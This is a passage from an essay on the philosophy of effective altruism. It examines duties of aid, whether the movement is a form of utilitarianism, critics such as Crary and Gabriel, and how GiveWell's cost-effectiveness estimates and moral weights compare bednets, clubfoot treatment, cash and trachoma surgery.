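| Singer, moderate version | One can prevent something very bad | When more would cost anything morally significant |
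| Rawls's natural duty of mutual aid | Another person is in need or jeopardy | At excessive risk or loss to the helper |
| Scanlon's Rescue Principle | One can prevent something very bad or relieve a dire plight | Beyond a slight or moderate sacrifice |
| Kant's duty of beneficence | Other people are in need | Before the helper would come to need help too |

For Rawls, natural duties hold between people regardless of their institutional ties, so the duty of mutual aid extends across borders. He thought people in the original position would choose this duty partly because everyone gains from knowing that others would help them in trouble. He did not define an excessive loss for a donor who could go on helping strangers indefinitely.

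Scanlon's principle is more demanding than Singer's moderate version in one respect, because it can require a moderate sacrifice even when that sacrifice is morally significant. Cullity lists Scanlon among the philosophers who had endorsed Singer's conclusion that failing to give is wrong. Scanlon later suggested that earlier contributions might count towards the limit on what a person must sacrifice, so that many small sacrifices could not add up to an unlimited one. Elizabeth Ashford has argued that contractualism is still extremely demanding in the world as it is. Someone who will die without help can object more strongly to a principle that lets others keep their money than a comfortable person can to giving up a little more.

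Kant's duty to help others is looser than Singer's. Kant thought nobody could rationally will a world in which people never helped each other, since anyone may need help. Each person must therefore make other people's happiness one of their aims, but has some freedom over whom to help and how much. Giving to a local hospice might satisfy this duty, though giving nothing to anyone in need would not.

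### From giving to giving where it does most good

None of these principles requires a donor to choose the most effective charity. By a commonly cited estimate, $40,000 could train one guide dog for a blind person in the United States or pay for surgery for 2,000 people blinded by trachoma, an eye infection. Pummer (2016), in *Whether and Where to Give*, supposes that the donor is permitted to keep the money. About half of the 300 or more people with whom he raised the issue found it plausible that the donor is therefore also permitted to give the money to any charity that does some good.

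Pummer's counterexample involves two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop either train, but not both, by putting your arm on the track and losing it. You may refuse to stop either, because losing an arm is a great sacrifice. But it seems wrong to save the one when the same sacrifice would save the hundred. Pummer concludes that, if all else is equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative that requires no greater sacrifice from you.

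This principle leaves donors some freedom. Pummer counts the loss of personal projects and attachments as a sacrifice, so a donor who cares deeply about blindness may support a charity for blind people that does slightly less good than another. Some charities may also be so hard to compare that none is best. The principle applies most clearly when one charity does much more good than another and the donor has no attachment to the worse one.

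*The All or Nothing Problem* (Horton, 2017) presents a puzzle in which two children are in danger, and you can do nothing, lose both arms to save one child, or lose both arms to save both. You may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong, because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. But if doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save one. By the same reasoning, a donor willing to give only to a mediocre charity ought to keep the money.

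Saving both children includes saving the one you would have saved anyway, so the case does not depend on weighing some people against others. The puzzle therefore arises even for someone who doubts that a hundred strangers count for more than one. Those doubts do matter when choosing between charities, because that usually means choosing between different people, as in the train case.

Horton's solution is that what you may do depends on whether you are willing to make the sacrifice. If you are willing to lose your arms for one child, you can no longer cite the loss as an excuse, so you ought to save both. If you won't save both, you ought at least to save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, points to two difficulties. On Horton's view, nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others ever goes beyond duty, because their willingness already made it obligatory.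 It also seems odd that someone who was willing to lose their arms but in the end kept them acted wrongly, while someone who never considered the sacrifice did not.

Pummer rejects the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". In one case, you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you to an agonising death on hot coals. A second button would kill you in the same way and save the same hundred, but would also spare another child the loss of a foot. Pressing the first button is wrong because the second is available. But it would be absurd to conclude that someone who won't press the second should let the hundred die. Pummer says that if you won't do the best thing, you may do the next best thing or nothing.

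That answer is more convincing than Horton's because it does not penalise people for being willing to help. It is also consistent with Horton and Pummer (2017), who argue in *Effective altruism for everyone* that anyone who is going to give to charity ought to give where the gift will do most good. A donor who picks a much worse charity may have chosen wrongly, but it does not follow that they should have kept the money.

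Pummer later developed his approach in *The Rules of Rescue*, which distinguishes reasons that make an act required from reasons that make it permissible not to do it. Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, doubts that this framework avoids controversial moral theory as well as Pummer hopes. But a person can share the judgement about the trains without accepting the framework or being a utilitarian.

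### Aid as something the poor can demand

Rich people may owe the poor help as a matter of justice, which would change how they should think about giving. Liberties' *Money, Justice, and Effective Altruism* identifies utilitarianism as the theory behind effective altruism and cites John Stuart Mill's admission that the idea of justice had always been one of the strongest obstacles to accepting utilitarianism. Mill thought justice differs from generosity because a particular person can claim what justice requires as a right.

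The philosopher Stephen Darwall made accountability central to moral obligation in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If someone is standing on your foot, your pain is a reason for them to move, and a bystander could point it out. You can also demand that they move, and blame them if they refuse. Singer's essay does not accommodate this distinction between a reason and a demand, because he uses "obligation" to mean only what a person ought to do. If aid is a matter of justice, a hungry person can demand it and resent a refusal, and owes the giver no special gratitude.

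The distinction also affects the step from giving to giving effectively. If you owe your neighbour $100, spending the money on bednets may do more good, but you still owe the debt. Pummer sets such debts aside by assuming that the main reasons for charity come from benevolence. Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries help to cause severe poverty through the global rules they impose. If he is right, many donors may owe compensation.

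Berkey (2024), in *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations*, replies that remedying global injustice requires moving resources from well-off people to the poor. He thinks effective giving is an appropriate way to do this, and will often be among the best ways for those who benefit from injustice to meet their obligations. Crisp and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Justice*, argue that some ways of reducing injustice achieve much more than others for the same money. Singer also quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has in excess belongs by natural right to the poor, so a donor can accept Singer's practical conclusion and regard the money as a debt to the poor.

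These replies work best if the rich owe help to the world's poor in general, since a donor can then start wherever the money would do the most good. They work less well for debts to particular people. A company owner who has underpaid workers owes the money to those workers, and cannot settle the debt by saving more lives somewhere else.

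## Is effective altruism a form of utilitarianism?

Singer concluded that rich people who keep money they could give away are doing wrong. MacAskill's 2019 definition of effective altruism includes no statement about what people ought to do. He defines it as two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the results to try to improve the world. He tentatively takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

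MacAskill compares writing this definition to engineering. He wanted a concept that fitted what the movement was already doing and that people with many moral views could use. He chose the wording partly so that non-utilitarians could accept it, so the fact that they can is weak evidence about how the movement reasons in practice.

He describes the definition as having four features:

- **Non-normative.** Effective altruism is something people do, and a person can do it without believing that anyone has a duty to. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 70% wanted a definition of this kind and 20% did not.
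- **Maximising.** The aim is to do as much good as possible with whatever resources a person has set aside for the purpose. How much to set aside is a separate matter.
- **Science-aligned.** Evidence includes surveys, theoretical models and careful argument as well as randomised trials.
- **Tentatively impartial and welfarist.** This feature had the least support among the leaders, with 52.5% in favour of including it and 25% against.

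### What the definition rules out

MacAskill states the fourth feature precisely. Two possible worlds with the same finite set of people are equally good if you can pair each person in the first world with a person in the second who has the same level of wellbeing, using everyone exactly once.

For example, suppose Ingrid has 4 units of wellbeing and Tomas has 18 in one world, and their levels are swapped in another. Pairing Ingrid in each world with Tomas in the other matches the levels, so the condition implies that the worlds are equally good. This rules out favouritism, because a compatriot of Ingrid's who counted her wellbeing double would score the first world at 26 and the second at 40.

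The condition does not require anyone to add up wellbeing. It does not settle whether (4, 18) is better than (9, 12), because the levels in one cannot be paired with equal levels in the other. A utilitarian and a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing disagree about that case. Both satisfy the condition, though, because both think that swapping Ingrid's and Tomas's positions would make no difference. MacAskill accordingly includes prioritarians, egalitarians and sufficientarians as well as utilitarians. The condition also leaves open whether adding happy people makes a world better, because it applies only to comparisons between worlds with the same people.

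The condition does exclude some views that have nothing to do with favouritism. If a species dies out and nobody's wellbeing changes, you can pair each person with themselves, so the loss makes the world no worse. The condition also excludes views about what people deserve. Suppose Tomas has a wellbeing level of 18 because he robbed Ingrid, whose level is 4. Many people would think it better if their positions were reversed, but under this condition the reversal would be exactly as good. Utilitarians agree, at least if the reversal has no further effects on anyone's wellbeing.

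### Utilitarianism one part at a time

Welfarism is part of utilitarianism, but MacAskill treats it as a working assumption of effective altruism. He thinks the best ways to improve wellbeing are, at present, roughly the best ways to do good of any kind. If the movement stopped believing this, it would revise the definition. MacAskill and Pummer add that a person who values biodiversity for its own sake can take up effective altruism as one project and conservation as another.

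The definition includes only the weaker kind of impartiality, so it allows a benefit to count for more when it goes to someone badly off.

Effective altruists need some form of aggregation. MacAskill and Pummer say that effective altruism prioritizes helping more people over fewer when all else is equal, so it favors restoring the sight of twenty people over restoring the sight of two. They think most people would also accept that saving some large number of people, perhaps two million, from losing their legs is better than saving two people from death. They don't require effective altruists to accept simple addition, on which enough headaches would outweigh a death. But someone who thought that numbers never matter would have no reason to prefer helping the twenty, so effective altruism is not compatible with every moral view.

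Consequentialism is the part of utilitarianism that MacAskill and Pummer most clearly leave out. They first consider saying that nobody has to pursue the project all the time, but they find this insufficient because someone who did might lie, steal or harm people to do more good. They therefore add "without violating constraints" to their definition. MacAskill's own definition doesn't include this condition, though he says the movement has a strong norm against reasoning that the ends justify the means. Their joint definition also doesn't specify what the constraints are, so a utilitarian who thinks there are none could accept it without changing how they act. Ellison's testimony suggests that Bankman-Fried thought this way.

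Utilitarians also hold that people must give up their own interests whenever others would gain more, whereas MacAskill's definition of effective altruism requires no sacrifice. He doesn't even include a duty for those who give to do so effectively, partly because it is hard to say who would have that duty. For example, someone who has already given away most of their money might want to give a little of the rest to a less effective charity they love. Many members of the movement still believe they have a duty. In its 2017 survey, 56.5% of respondents saw effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7% saw it as an opportunity. That survey did not offer the answer "both", which 42% had chosen in 2015.

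A person can therefore accept the whole definition while rejecting both consequentialism and simple addition. MacAskill and Pummer go further and call it a "category mistake" to equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, because effective altruism is a project, not a theory. But it could still be a project that only utilitarians have much reason to take up.

Effective altruism and utilitarianism can be close in practice. MacAskill thinks effective altruists would be unlikely to work on rectifying an injustice if they believed that something else would do more good overall. Suppose $100,000 could either recover wages that an employer stole or buy enough bednets to save about 18 children. A utilitarian would buy the nets, and so would an effective altruist who was using the money for effective altruism, even one who believed that wage theft was bad in itself. But this effective altruist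 could consistently spend other money on recovering the wages, while a utilitarian would think that money should go to bednets too.

### Thin and thick versions, and what members believe

Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, distinguishes a thin version of effective altruism from a thick one. The thin version holds that people should do the most good they can, which involves using a substantial part of their spare resources, but lets them decide what is good. Even this goes further than MacAskill's definition, which contains no "should". The thick version adds that good outcomes are those with less suffering and fewer early deaths, that people should always maximise the sum of wellbeing, and that they should compare options using tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis and randomised trials.

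Gabriel directs his criticisms at the thick version, mainly because it gives no independent weight to equality, urgent need or rights. He accepts that not every member of the movement holds all the beliefs in the thick version, but thinks they explain many of the movement's judgements. Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, replies that if people who accept only the thin version are effective altruists, then the thin version is effective altruism. The thick version is the view of effective altruists who are also utilitarians.

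Berkey is right about who counts as a member. But the beliefs most members hold are more useful for understanding why the movement funds what it does than the beliefs all members must hold. In the 2017 survey, members reported which moral philosophy, if any, they leaned towards.

| Answer in 2017 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 52.8% |
| Consequentialism other than utilitarianism | 12.6% |
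| Virtue ethics, which starts from good character | 5.2% |
| Deontology | 3.9% |
| No opinion, or not familiar with the terms | 25.5% |

In the movement's 2019 survey, which had 2,513 valid responses, Rethink Charity (2019) found that 80.7% identified with consequentialism, especially the utilitarian kind. In 2017 the figure was 65.4%, or about 88% of those who chose any theory. If the 2019 figure leaves out people with no opinion, the share may have fallen rather than risen.

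Like the 2017 survey, the 2019 one did not use a random sample, and it mostly reached people who followed the movement's own media. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question. MacAskill met one who thought "utilitarianism" meant any moral theory that a mathematical utility function could represent. Still, if most people in the movement rejected consequentialism, only a very large bias could have hidden it. Professional philosophers hold quite different views. Berkey cites a survey of 931 of them in which 25.9% accepted or leaned towards deontology and 18.2% virtue ethics.

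### What non-utilitarians could share

McMahan accepts that many or even most people in the movement are utilitarians, but denies that effective altruism depends on utilitarianism. He points out in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* that neither Singer's nor Unger's argument for giving assumed that everyone's wellbeing must have equal weight. Berkey tries to identify what members do have to believe, and arrives at four commitments:

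1. People's needs and interests give others strong reasons to help them.
2. Everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live.
3. People trying to improve the world should follow the best evidence they can get at reasonable cost.
4. Well-off people have at least some unconditional obligation to help.

The fourth is inconsistent with MacAskill's definition, as Berkey acknowledges. Berkey imagines a multimillionaire who gives away a tenth of one percent of her income but chooses the charities very carefully. He thinks she can't plausibly call herself an effective altruist, but on MacAskill's definition she is taking part in effective altruism, if only in a small way.

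Berkey compares these commitments to what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Rawls expected that citizens of a free society would always disagree about religion and morality, but thought they could all support the same core liberal ideas. Similarly, a libertarian who thinks governments may not tax people to help the foreign poor could join a utilitarian who thinks they should, because both believe individuals ought to give.

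Berkey points out a limit to the comparison. Rawls's citizens can cooperate fairly without settling their deeper disagreements, but effective altruists have to keep arguing about theirs, because the answers affect what counts as improving the world. For example, whether preventing extinction should come first depends partly on whether it is good to create happy people. The four commitments don't settle that question, so although they are enough to hold a movement together, they are not enough to determine how to divide its money.

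In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) defends a simpler core he calls "beneficentrism", the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be one of the central projects of a person's life. He also describes it as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". Utilitarians think beneficentrism covers everything fundamental in morality, but other people can combine it with further duties. For instance, an American might have a special obligation to fight racism at home, and could meet it first and then give to prevent malaria abroad.

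Chappell does keep one controversial part of utilitarianism, its readiness to choose whichever option helps more people. The head of Oxfam GB had said that the charity should not work only in countries where schooling is cheap, such as Bangladesh, because that would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell supposes that the money for educating 100 children in South Sudan could educate 1,000 in Bangladesh. Spending it in South Sudan would leave 900 more children without help. A prioritarian might object that the South Sudanese children are worse off. But if schooling benefits each child equally, the prioritarian would have to give a South Sudanese child's benefit more than ten times the weight to favour South Sudan. If the choice were between 100 children and 120, a much smaller difference in weight would be enough. Non-utilitarians can therefore easily agree with Chappell when one option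 helps far more people, but they have more reason to disagree when the numbers are close.

### Crary's objection

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary denies that the movement is neutral between moral theories. She objects to an assumption that she thinks effective altruists inherit from consequentialism, that moral thinking means stepping back from one's own situation and comparing states of the world from a detached point of view. Her objection doesn't require every effective altruist to be a consequentialist. Crary also attributes to McMahan the claim that effective altruism is "independent of any theoretical commitments" and calls it false. McMahan applied those words to Singer's and Unger's arguments, not to the movement, but Crary's case doesn't depend on the quotation.

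Crary prefers a tradition that includes the Oxford philosophers Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. In this tradition, people need a developed sensitivity to see what matters in a situation, and acting rightly means responding justly to it. Depending on the situation, that may mean improving people's wellbeing or giving them what they are owed. Foot held that the aim of making others happier is one part of morality, not an external standard for judging the rest. If Foot was right, someone who pays a debt instead of helping a needier stranger has not produced a morally worse result. Crary concludes that effective altruists' talk of doing "the most good" is confused.

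This is a serious objection to consequentialism, but a weaker one to the project that MacAskill and Pummer define. By "good" they mean benefits to others, and Crary agrees that benefiting others is sometimes the right aim. When it is, a person with $5,500 can sensibly ask whether bednets or cash would help people more. Foot's view implies only that the answer doesn't always determine what to do.

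Crary is right that the definition has theoretical commitments. Anyone who uses it has to rank outcomes by how much wellbeing they contain, without asking who deserves what or who owes what to whom. This commits them to much less than utilitarianism, but a follower of Foot could reasonably refuse to rank outcomes this way.

Crary also argues that detached comparison leads to bad decisions. In 2019, eight of the groups given one of Animal Charity Evaluators' top two ratings dealt with farmed animals, and six of those worked mainly on improving conditions within industrial farming. She thinks such ratings undervalue groups whose results are harder to measure. Her examples include vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States that work through churches and local markets.

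In response to this kind of criticism, Chappell argues that effective altruists should support trying to change a system if the evidence as a whole suggests that it would do more good than safer options. Otherwise, he says, the critics have no basis for thinking it the better choice. He adds that effective altruists already make very rough estimates of the value of preventing extinction, so they could do the same for the harms of racism.

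That is a good answer to anyone who thinks activism would do more good. It doesn't answer Crary's deeper objection, because the dilemma assumes that expected benefit is the right test, and she thinks people can owe each other justice whatever the expected benefit. Even so, people who campaign against factory farms want the farms to close, so they too have reason to care whether a campaign is likely to succeed.

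### Whether a project can have the wrong priorities

People can object to effective altruism's priorities on moral grounds even if effective altruism itself makes no moral claims. A plan to build a dam makes no moral claims, but villagers can still object that it will flood their homes. MacAskill and Pummer accept that moral claims can count for or against a project.

Some critics share effective altruism's aim but think its members are pursuing it badly. They might argue, for example, that a campaign for an international law against buying natural resources from dictatorships would help the poor more than anything effective altruists now fund. MacAskill calls this an "in-house dispute" and not a criticism of effective altruism itself. He is right about the definition, but the criticism still applies to the people who decide where the money goes. If a foundation's staff overlooked a much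 better option, people may have died because of that mistake.

Other critics reject the aim. They might think that a donor should help workers recover stolen wages before buying bednets for strangers. Effective altruists can reply that theirs is only one project among many, and that the donor is free to pursue justice separately. But as the movement's own principles emphasise, the donor can spend each dollar only once. A donor who puts a whole charitable budget into effective altruism has decided to spend none of it on recovering the wages, and that decision needs a moral defence, which this reply doesn't provide.

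Making no moral claims limits what effective altruists can say about other people's priorities. Berkey points out that they often criticise people who give to opera houses or spend all their spare money on luxuries. But if nobody has any obligation to care about distant strangers, a person who really prefers opera has made no mistake.

In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim raises a similar problem about guide dogs. Singer and MacAskill both criticise gifts to guide-dog charities by comparing them with preventing trachoma. But these donors may want a society that fully includes blind people, which is a different aim from preventing as much blindness as possible. Lim thinks that effective altruists who claim to be neutral between moral views should say only that wellbeing is one thing worth promoting, and that preventing trachoma promotes it more effectively. A donor could accept both claims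 and still give to guide-dog charities.

MacAskill is not neutral in this way, because he excludes views on which things other than wellbeing are good in themselves. He can therefore consistently rank preventing trachoma above training guide dogs. But to tell the donor to act on that ranking, he would need a moral premise that his definition lacks. Berkey's premise is that everyone's needs matter equally and that well-off people must give this real weight in how they live. Chappell's milder premise is that some good choices are morally better than others, but that it generally isn't reasonable to criticise someone for supporting an excellent cause that isn't the best one.

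Chappell's premise is enough for the guide-dog case. A non-utilitarian can believe that saving many people's sight is better than providing one guide dog, and say so without accusing the donor of doing wrong. But this is still a moral claim. The donor can ask why many people's sight should outweigh one blind person's full inclusion in society. To answer, an effective altruist needs some way to add up benefits to different people.

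## How cost-effectiveness estimates add up benefits to different people

GiveWell has to add up benefits to different people whenever it recommends a grant, and it publishes its calculations. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) very roughly estimates that a $10,000 donation could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. To compare these outcomes, GiveWell estimates how many people each programme would help and by how much, then converts the results to a single unit.

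### From a million dollars to 170 deaths averted

In December 2024 GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for about 35 million nets in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Zambia. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, published a year later, includes a simplified calculation of what $1 million does in Nigeria.

| Step | GiveWell's estimate | Running result |
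|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 | 49,500 children |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 additional children |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 46,000 years of protection |
| Yearly risk of dying from malaria without a net | 0.68% | 314 expected deaths |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | 170 deaths averted |

Buying and delivering a net costs less than $5. Reaching a young child costs more because many nets go to older people and some go unused. This works out to about $5,875 for each young child's death averted. GiveWell's final estimate is about $4,300 per life saved. It seems to be lower mainly because nets also save older children and adults.

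These figures already involve moral assumptions, even before anyone puts a value on a death. The total of 170 is a sum across tens of thousands of families, and it would be the same whichever children survived. The model also excludes any net that replaces one a child would have had anyway, because it counts only the difference the money makes.

The model also assumes that a chance of saving a life can be counted as a fraction of a life saved. On these figures, a net lowers a child's risk of dying by about 1 in 220, so it counts as 1/220 of a life saved. Likewise, GiveWell takes 15% off the estimated benefit of the Nigerian nets because it thinks other funders might have paid for them.

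The factual inputs are uncertain too. GiveWell's range for the risk of dying from malaria is 0.34% to 1.02% a year. Changing that number alone moves the estimated value of the Nigerian programme from 7 to 22 times the value of giving the same money to poor people as cash, with a best guess of 15 times.

In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant so far, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), of which Coefficient Giving (2026) is paying $212 million. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the money will pay for about 92 million nets, half of which would not have been distributed otherwise, and avert about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death averted.

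GiveWell also tested its model against a survey of births and deaths in the DRC. *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* reports that children born in the year after a net campaign had 16% lower mortality than those born just before it. The model implied a fall of at most about 14%. The agreement is encouraging, but the confidence interval for the first year runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone cannot rule out that the nets had no effect. The evidence was stronger when GiveWell jointly tested all the groups of children born after the campaigns. Its main estimate comes from a review of earlier studies in several countries.

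### One scale for death, disability and income

Counting deaths is enough to compare two malaria programmes, but not to compare bed nets with clubfoot treatment. Health economists often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life. To calculate the DALYs a condition causes, they multiply the years people live with it by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years of life it takes away. Suppose a disease makes someone deaf for ten years and then kills them five years early. With a weight of 0.333 for deafness, it causes 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, instead counts years lived, adjusted for health.

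DALYs leave out income, so GiveWell uses its own "moral weights". One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year, where consumption means the goods and services that a person uses. GiveWell (2025) lists these values:

| Outcome | Units |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of one healthy year to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
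| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

GiveWell assigns 116 units to preventing the death of a child under five from malaria, an average across the ages at which those children die. The $10,000 donation would produce about 15 units if given as cash, 240 if spent on clubfoot treatment (8 × 30) and 232 if spent on malaria prevention (2 × 116). Malaria prevention would overtake clubfoot treatment if GiveWell lowered the value of preventing clubfoot from 30 to 28.

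In the Nigerian calculation, 170 deaths averted at 116 units each come to about 19,700 units, roughly six times what $1 million in cash would produce. Preventing young children's deaths accounts for half of the benefits in the model. Another 20% comes from preventing older people's deaths, and 30% from the higher incomes that children earn later if they avoid malaria. Including these doubles the figure to about 12 times cash. GiveWell then adds 53% for other effects and subtracts 4% for risks specific to the charity and 15% for displacing other funders, which brings the estimate to 15 times cash.

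These estimates assume that enough gains in income can outweigh a child's death. On GiveWell's weights, doubling 117 people's consumption for a year does slightly more good than saving one young child from malaria. Many people would reject that, including some of those GiveWell is trying to help.

### Where the weights came from

GiveWell at first preferred to leave such judgements to donors. Later it asked its staff for weights, and by August 2019 it valued preventing the death of a child under five at 47 units and the death of anyone older at 85. But its staff knew little about the lives of the people its programmes served, so it paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people in similar circumstances. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the survey of about 1,820 people in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana.

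Interviewers used two main methods. In one, they asked people to imagine a disease with a 20 in 1,000 chance of killing them over ten years, and a medicine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. People were willing to pay an average of $204 to protect a child under five and $169 to protect someone older. Dividing $204 by the 0.005 reduction in risk gives a value of about $40,800 for a young child's life.

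In the other method, interviewers asked people to choose between two programmes for their community. For example, one might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other might save five children and give $1,000 each to ten. Interviewers then raised the number of families receiving cash. About 54% eventually switched to the programme with more cash, and 8% always chose cash. The remaining 38% always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers.

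| Source | Preventing a death under five | Preventing a death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, paying for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choosing programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's decision after the survey | 100 | 100 |

Both methods gave higher values than the staff had, especially for young children. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports two common reasons. Some people stressed what a child might go on to achieve, and others said no amount of money could justify giving up the chance to save a life.

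The exact numbers are not very reliable. Only about 34% of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, though IDinsight's estimates for the medicine excluded people who failed a basic test of understanding. In an earlier pilot, making an imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, so asking about the more effective vaccine would give a value of life one-fifteenth as high.

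GiveWell (2020) says that extreme valuations, such as the refusals to trade a life for cash, are "not helpful for resource allocation", and suggests that some people may have said what they thought they should, or may regard life as too sacred to price. In a follow-up study in Kenya and India, IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child. These people may believe that smaller benefits to many people cannot add up to one life. If so, they are rejecting the idea of a price rather than naming a very high one, and an average cannot represent their view.

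GiveWell's figure of 100 for the value of a life relative to income was a compromise between the survey in Kenya and Ghana and its other evidence. In 2020 it refined the weights for different ages, basing them 60% on a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 30% on the number of years a death takes away and 10% on one staff member's earlier weights. GiveWell calls the overall result unsatisfactory because it grew out of separate projects and practical adjustments, with no clear rationale.

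A different theory of why death is bad could also change the weights a great deal. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares programmes by their effects on life satisfaction, estimated that preventing a young child's death is worth 154 doublings of consumption if death is bad because of the good life it takes away. The estimate falls to 33 if the loss also depends on how strongly the child is psychologically connected to their future, since infants have only weak connections to theirs.

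This disagreement matters less for bednets than for programmes that raise incomes. If a young child's death counted for 33 units and nothing else in the Nigerian model changed, nets would still do nearly 10 times as much good as cash. GiveWell funds few programmes that raise incomes, and says that some would pass its threshold if it doubled the value it places on consumption.

### Why the logarithm favours the poor

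GiveWell assigns the same value to any doubling of a person's consumption, whatever they start with. The benefit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of consumption after the change to consumption before it. An extra $1,000 doubles the consumption of someone living on $1,000 a year, which is worth 1 unit. The same $1,000 raises the consumption of someone living on $100,000 by 1%, which is worth 0.014 units. So a donor with $1,000 does about 70 times as much good by giving it to the poorer person.

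This does not give the poor priority. An extra $100,000 would also double the richer person's consumption, and that doubling counts as much in the model as the poorer person's. Suppose a government could either double the poorer person's consumption or give the richer person another $115,000, without making anyone else worse off. The richer person would gain about 1.1 units, so giving them the money would score higher in the model, but a prioritarian could still favour the poorer person. In the model, giving money to the poor is better only because the same amount benefits them more.

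Ligon and Woolley (2022), in *GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor*, point out that using the logarithm of consumption to measure benefits is an assumption. It implies that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If the value of a dollar falls faster than that as consumption rises, giving money to the very poorest does more good than GiveWell's models suggest.

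### Ord's argument for comparing costs

Ord (2013) argues in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* that ignoring these comparisons costs lives. If one programme would save 1,000 people and another would save 10,000 for the same price, a funder who chooses the first leaves 9,000 more people to die. Ord thinks every plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. In the cases he has in mind, the better programme doesn't require anyone to violate rights or act dishonestly, so he concludes that people with very different theories should all favour it.

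How much this matters in practice depends on how widely programmes differ. Ord used a 2006 report that covered 108 ways of improving health in developing countries. They averted between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000. For the same money, the best averted 15,000 times as many DALYs as the worst and 60 times as many as the median. He accepted that the estimates were rough. But even if the best was only a tenth as effective as estimated and the worst was ten times as effective, the best would still avert 150 times as many.

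GiveWell had already found serious mistakes in that report. The report estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY averted, which placed the treatment among the best options on its list. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes five errors in the spreadsheet behind this figure. Correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43, though GiveWell thought the true cost was between $30 and $80. Errors like this are especially likely near the top of a ranking, because a programme can get there either by being very good or by having its costs underestimated.

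Comparing the best programme with the median is also misleading, because a donor who picks programmes at random will sometimes pick an excellent one and will achieve the mean on average. In Ord's data the mean was 23 DALYs per $1,000, so the best programme was about 13 times as good as a random choice. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) also found large differences in newer data on health, education and climate policy. After allowing for the weaknesses of such data, it estimated that the best measurable programmes in a field are usually 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean.

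Ord's argument still holds after this correction. If the best programme is five times as good as the average one, a budget that could have saved 1,000 people saves only 200 when a funder chooses at random. But his reply to people who dispute the measurements is now weaker. He said that reasonable choices about disability weights, age and future benefits could change a DALY figure by as much as a factor of two, which hardly matters when programmes differ a hundredfold. If they differ threefold, errors of that size in opposite directions could reverse their ranking.

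Ord also says that cost-effectiveness analysis does not trade lives against money, because it only compares the benefits that a fixed budget could buy. That is true when all the options improve health. But GiveWell also compares health with income, so it has to decide how much consumption is worth a life.

### Guide dogs and trachoma

Ord illustrates his argument with the familiar choice between one $40,000 guide dog and trachoma surgery for 2,000 people. He started from a source's figures of $7.14 per eye and a 77% cure rate, or less than $20 per person cured. But the operation treats eyelids that have turned inwards so that the lashes scrape the eye. It can prevent blindness, but it generally can't restore sight already lost to trachoma.

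GiveWell's *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009) pointed this out four years before Ord's essay. It assumed that an operation costs $20 to $60 and that the condition returns in half of patients. If half of patients would otherwise go blind, preventing one case of blindness costs $80 to $240. If only 5% would, it costs well over $1,000. At $1,000 a case, the price of a guide dog would pay for preventing 40 cases of blindness instead of 2,000.

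The forum post *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017) brought these doubts to the movement's attention. Singer, who had repeated the example in a TED talk, replied that he should have said "preventing" rather than "curing", and that the point would be just as strong if the number were 400, or even 40. A doctor married to Ord considered $100 per case a reasonable estimate, but warned that nobody had good data on how many patients would go blind without surgery.

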